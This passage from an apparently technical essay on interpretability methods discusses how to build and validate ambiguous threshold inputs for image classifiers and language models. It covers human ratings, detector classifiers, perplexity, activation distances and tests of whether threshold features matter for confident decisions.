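A high label-preservation rate is good for finding a classifier's mistakes, but people should see both classes about equally often in a naturally ambiguous image. Mimicry's digits come closest, with people seeing one class 46% of the time and the other 42%. DeepJanus has the highest label preservation for digits, 69%, because most of its images still look like the original digit.

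The results are much worse for photographs. On CIFAR-10, people saw the original class five times as often as the target, although the classifier was nearly undecided. On ImageNet, they saw one of the two intended classes only about a quarter of the time. They usually recognised something, but it was mostly another class. Some of these errors may come from confusing similar classes, since the ten classes included three kinds of shark and two kinds of ray. Sinvad preserved the original class slightly more often, which Weißl and colleagues think is because it tends to blur a photograph without changing what it shows. With only ten images per program, small differences could be due to chance.

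A more recent method makes more realistic images without making them ambiguous. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026), a study with the same first author, introduced the method, called HyNeA. It adds a small network to a diffusion model and trains that network for each image until the classifier makes a chosen mistake. People rated the realism of HyNeA's ImageNet pictures at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for Mimicry's. They still saw the original class in 79% of HyNeA's pictures and 29% of Mimicry's.

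Both programs were searching for misclassifications, and Mimicry used different goals from those in its original study, so this comparison does not measure how well either program finds thresholds. HyNeA's pictures are realistic but mostly unambiguous, so they have the same problem for feature analysis as imperceptible pixel changes. A researcher could train the added network towards a logit difference of zero and require that people also disagree about how to classify the pictures, but this would need testing.

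Human answers vary even for ordinary images. In *The Confusion is Real* (2026), people labelled some images twice and gave a different label the second time in 17% of cases. Participants identified at most two accidental clicks per 100 images, so carelessness explains little of this. For one picture of a boy, 71% changed their answer, and a researcher who wants naturally ambiguous inputs can start with pictures like it. Because answers to ordinary images vary, ratings of built images need a baseline of ordinary images rated by the same people.

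### Training a classifier to spot built inputs

A second classifier can look for differences that people miss. The researcher trains it on equal numbers of built and natural inputs and tests it on new ones. If the two populations are the same, no classifier can exceed 50% accuracy in the long run. The best possible accuracy is

$$\frac12+\frac12\,TV$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical populations and 1 for populations that do not overlap. An accuracy of 70% therefore means that they overlap by at most 60%. An accuracy near 50% is weaker evidence, because a better classifier might still find a difference.

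The choice of natural inputs determines what such a test measures. Generated images often contain faint traces of the generator, which would let the classifier separate them from photographs even if the model under study ignored these traces. Passing the photographs through the same encoder and decoder gives them similar traces. The photographs should also be borderline cases, or the classifier may only learn to tell ambiguous pictures from clear ones.

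*Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2025) builds this kind of classifier into the generator. Its program, ARGUS, mixes the latent code of an original image with a small share of another image's code. One classifier learns to tell mixed codes from original ones, another does the same for the finished pictures, and the generator learns to fool both. This should make the pictures more realistic, but it also means that these two classifiers cannot independently check the results, although a new one trained on the finished pictures could.

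ARGUS made pictures with mixing levels of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Duan and colleagues measured realism with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures. For ImageNet pictures used to test the classifier ResNet50, average similarity to the original fell from 0.90 at level 0.1 to 0.58 at level 0.3. Ten people also rated pictures of digits and CIFAR-10 objects against their originals, and the average rating was above 3 out of 4 even at level 0.3.

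These measurements capture similarity to one picture, which is only part of realism, since a genuine photograph of a different dog would score low. The measurements also stop before the levels where a threshold often lies. At a level of 0.2, ResNet50 misclassified 49% of the pictures, but the errors were spread over an average of 32 classes per original image, so the near-even split was rarely between two particular answers. The fall in similarity between 0.1 and 0.3 suggests that pictures nearer the middle of the path would look less like either original.

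A generator trained on real data can produce unrealistic pictures even without such mixing. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) found that diffusion models sometimes generate samples between two clusters of training data, where real data almost never occur. This happened more between nearby clusters and less when the model had more training data. A latent path between two classes is meant to cross the space between clusters, so using a generative model does not guarantee realistic pictures.

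### Perplexity and nearest words

Text has a counterpart to image likelihood called perplexity. For a prompt of *n* tokens, it is

$$PPL=\exp\left(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P(t_i\mid t_1,\ldots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

where P is the probability that a language model gives to each token after the ones before it. Ordinary prose has a lower perplexity than a random list of words. A researcher can compare the perplexity of edited prompts with that of natural prompts of the same length and type.

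Perplexity averages over all tokens, so it can hide one strange word. If an edit lowers the probability of one token in a 50-token prompt from 0.1 to 0.0001, perplexity rises by only about 15%. The lowest single-token probability is therefore worth recording too. A prompt with very low perplexity can also be unusual, since one that repeats the same sentence many times is easy to predict. These points follow from the formula, and evidence on how well perplexity identifies unrealistic threshold prompts is hard to find.

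Perplexity also cannot measure whether the evidence makes sense. In the parcel example, the twelve neighbours' statements about the day are fluent, but few real documents contain such a neat list of contradictions. To test for these problems, researchers could ask readers whether the prompt seems natural and, separately, which day it supports.

A blended embedding has no perplexity, because a language model gives probabilities only to real tokens. Looking up the word nearest to a blend of two embeddings also reveals almost nothing. By straight-line distance, the first word is closer than the second until α = 0.5, so blends at 0.1 and 0.49 may have the same nearest word even if the model answers them differently.

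An older experiment gives a stronger reason for caution. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, trained continuous prompts, which are lists of numbers placed where token embeddings would normally go. They wanted each prompt to make GPT-2 perform one task while its nearest words stated something else, such as the definition of another task. The training minimised

$$\ell(p)+\gamma\,\frac{\lVert p-e\rVert^2}{L}$$

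where ℓ is the error on the task, p is the continuous prompt, e contains the embeddings of the unrelated text and L is its length in tokens. The weight γ was usually 0.01.

Khashabi and colleagues trained prompts for five classification tasks while pushing the words nearest to each prompt to match one of 62 unrelated texts. The nearest words typically matched at least 94% of the chosen text, though one task reached only 86%. Accuracy fell by less than 2% compared with prompts trained without the restriction. For classifying film reviews, average accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.9%. The mismatch between a prompt's nearest words and its function was greater in larger models and with longer prompts, but very short prompts were hard to match to an unrelated text while keeping their accuracy.

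Khashabi and colleagues' result shows that an embedding's nearest words are not a reliable test of what it does. They searched for misleading prompts on purpose, so the result does not show that a straight blend of "apples" and "bananas" has a hidden function. The researcher still has to look at what the model does with the blend, including how it answers other questions about it. If the model is halfway between "yes" and "no" on a question about the blend's colour, it should still be confident that the blend is a fruit.

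### Comparing internal activations

The third question, about how the model processes an input, calls for a look at its activations. One measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which compares the activations h of one input with those of many natural inputs:

$$D^2=(h-m)^\top C^{-1}(h-m)$$

where m is the mean and C the covariance matrix of the natural activations. It counts a deviation as larger if natural inputs rarely vary in that direction. With thousands of units, C is hard to estimate, so the researcher would normally reduce the activations to a few dozen main directions first.

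Whether an input looks normal also depends on the reference group. Suppose ducks have an average activity of +3 on one feature and rabbits −3, each with a standard deviation of 1. An input at 0 is three standard deviations from each class's mean, so it looks abnormal compared with either class. But it lies exactly at the mean of the two classes combined, so it looks normal compared with the combined group, even if no natural input has an activity of 0.

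Natural borderline inputs are the right reference. If they also have activities near 0, a built input at 0 is not unusual. The researcher should compare several layers, since an image's activity may be unusual in early layers and ordinary in later ones, or the reverse. If every activation at some layer closely matches that of a natural borderline input, the rest of the network will process the two inputs in much the same way. Agreement in only a few dozen directions is weaker evidence, because the inputs may differ in unmeasured directions.

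### Realism against control over the evidence

The more natural an input is, the harder it usually is to control exactly what evidence it contains. The ranks below run from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). A direct comparison of all five methods is hard to find, so the order is a judgement.

| Method | Realism | Control over evidence | Basis for the ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened natural inputs | 1 | 5 | Realism by definition, control by argument |
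| Evidence edits in prompts | 2 | 1 | Argument alone |
| Latent paths between images | 3 | 4 | Human ratings and measured duck–rabbit curves, but no ratings against pixel blends |
| Pixel blends | 4 | 3 | Their appearance and the likelihood results, otherwise argument |
| Blended embeddings | 5 | 2 | Measured answer curves for control, argument for realism |

Screened natural inputs come from the data distribution, but they can still be an unrepresentative sample of it. For example, a search for small logit differences may select badly cropped photographs and prompts with missing words. The researcher also cannot hold the evidence fixed while varying other details, because each input comes with its own evidence.

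Evidence edits let the researcher count the statements on each side and shuffle everything else. How realistic the edited prompts are depends on the writer, but a carefully written one should resemble ordinary text more closely than a double exposure resembles an ordinary photograph.

Blended embeddings can change a single word in very small steps without changing the rest of the prompt. They rank last for realism because a model never receives a blend of two tokens in normal use. This may matter less if later layers process the blend like an ordinary word, so comparing activations is especially useful here. Pixel blends allow exact control of each pixel, but it is hard to control which class the resulting image resembles. Latent paths produce more realistic images, but many features change together, and different seeds can give different evidence at the same α.

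The ranks suggest using two methods together. For prompts, a researcher can measure choice covariation on evidence edits and then check the result on natural borderline prompts. For images, latent paths can replace the evidence edits if people confirm that the pictures near the threshold are ambiguous.

### Do the same features drive confident decisions?

Even a realistic threshold input differs from most of a model's inputs, because most inputs are easy. A feature that decides close cases may matter little on inputs where the model is confident.

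There is a good argument that findings at the threshold should matter for easy inputs too, since the network uses the same weights for both. If the logit difference is roughly a weighted sum of features, a feature that adds 2 logits per unit of activity at the threshold also adds 2 logits per unit on an easy input. The results of Kumaran and colleagues are compatible with this, since the average logit difference rose steadily with the strength of the evidence. However, a steady rise in the total does not prove that the same features contribute at every level of evidence.

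Even under a weighted sum, a feature's importance can change greatly. By the earlier formula, an independent feature's correlation with the sum at the threshold depends on its weight and on how much it varies between exemplars. On ordinary inputs, its contribution depends instead on how much it differs between the two classes:

$$w_i\,(m_{iA}-m_{iB})$$

where w_i is the feature's weight, and m_iA and m_iB are its average activities on ordinary inputs of the two classes.

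Suppose one feature responds to a duck's bill and another to water in the background, both with a weight of 1. Ordinary ducks and rabbits differ by 8 units on the bill feature and by 1 on the water feature, so the bill provides 8 of the 9 logits that separate them. At the threshold, all the exemplars have a similar half-formed bill, so the bill feature has a standard deviation of only 0.2, while the water feature has a standard deviation of 1. The correlation with the sum is 0.20 for the bill and 0.98 for the water. Choice covariation would rank the water above the bill, even though the bill matters far more in ordinary pictures.

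Exemplars whose bills vary more would reduce this problem, but it would remain if the network is strongly nonlinear. For example, a unit that responds only to a complete bill is inactive for every half-formed one, so its activity cannot covary with the choice at the threshold. Other features may matter only when the evidence is balanced. A slight preference for the first option, for example, can decide a close case but is too small to outweigh 12 logits of evidence.

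Direct evidence on how often each case occurs is hard to find, but a result from Duan and colleagues weakly supports some overlap. They added 1,000 interpolated pictures to the training data of a CIFAR-10 classifier and trained it further. With a mixing level of 0.3, its accuracy on ordinary test pictures rose from 85.2% to 88.0%, compared with 85.7% in their comparison run. The classifier therefore learned something from the mixed pictures that helped with ordinary ones. But the mixed pictures were not at the threshold, and a gain from extra, varied training data doesn't show which features the classifier uses.

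### Testing threshold features on ordinary inputs

A researcher could repeat the analysis on natural borderline inputs to check whether the result depends on how the threshold inputs were constructed. They could collect photographs on which people disagree, group those with a similar share of "duck" answers, and keep the groups where the model's own split is between 30% and 70%. Selecting on human answers preserves the variation in the model's logits, whereas selecting for logit differences near zero would remove it. The share of people who answer "duck" is only a rough measure of the evidence in a photograph, so the evidence will still vary somewhat within each group.

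The researcher can then compare how strongly each feature covaries with the choice on built and natural inputs. Sampling error makes two such sets of estimates look less alike than they are. The usual correction is

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r}{\sqrt{R_1R_2}}$$

where r is the correlation between the two sets, and R₁ and R₂ are the correlations that each analysis would have with a repeat of itself on new inputs. If r is 0.45, R₁ is 0.6 and R₂ is 0.5, the corrected correlation is 0.82, so most of the apparent disagreement is noise. A high value would make the construction method a less likely explanation of the result. It would not show that the features cause the choice or matter for easy inputs.

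That requires the test suggested earlier for imperceptible changes, in which the researcher changes the features while the model processes easy inputs. For example, the researcher can run the model on a clear duck photograph and replace a feature's activity with its value from a clear rabbit photograph. The new value is within the feature's ordinary range, although its combination with the other features may be unusual. Averaging over many pairs reduces the influence of any odd pair.

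The researcher should again record the change in the logit difference. If the difference falls from 12 to 11.2, the feature contributed 0.8 logits, but the probability of "duck" stays above 99.99%. Replacing randomly chosen features gives a baseline. The researcher should also replace groups of related features, since several features may carry the same information and the others may compensate when only one is replaced.

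Researchers should try the same change in activity at the threshold and at several levels between the threshold and the clear photographs. In the example with the bill and the water, lowering either feature by one unit would reduce the logit difference by 1 at every level, because the model is a plain weighted sum. The features differ in importance only when the researcher swaps in realistic values, which lowers the logit difference by 8 for the bill and 1 for the water. If a one-unit change instead has a large effect at the threshold and almost none on clear photographs, the feature's role depends on the evidence being balanced.

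This test should also include features that differ strongly between ordinary ducks and rabbits but showed no choice covariation. Without them, the test can show that a threshold feature is unimportant for easy decisions, but it cannot find important features that the threshold analysis missed.
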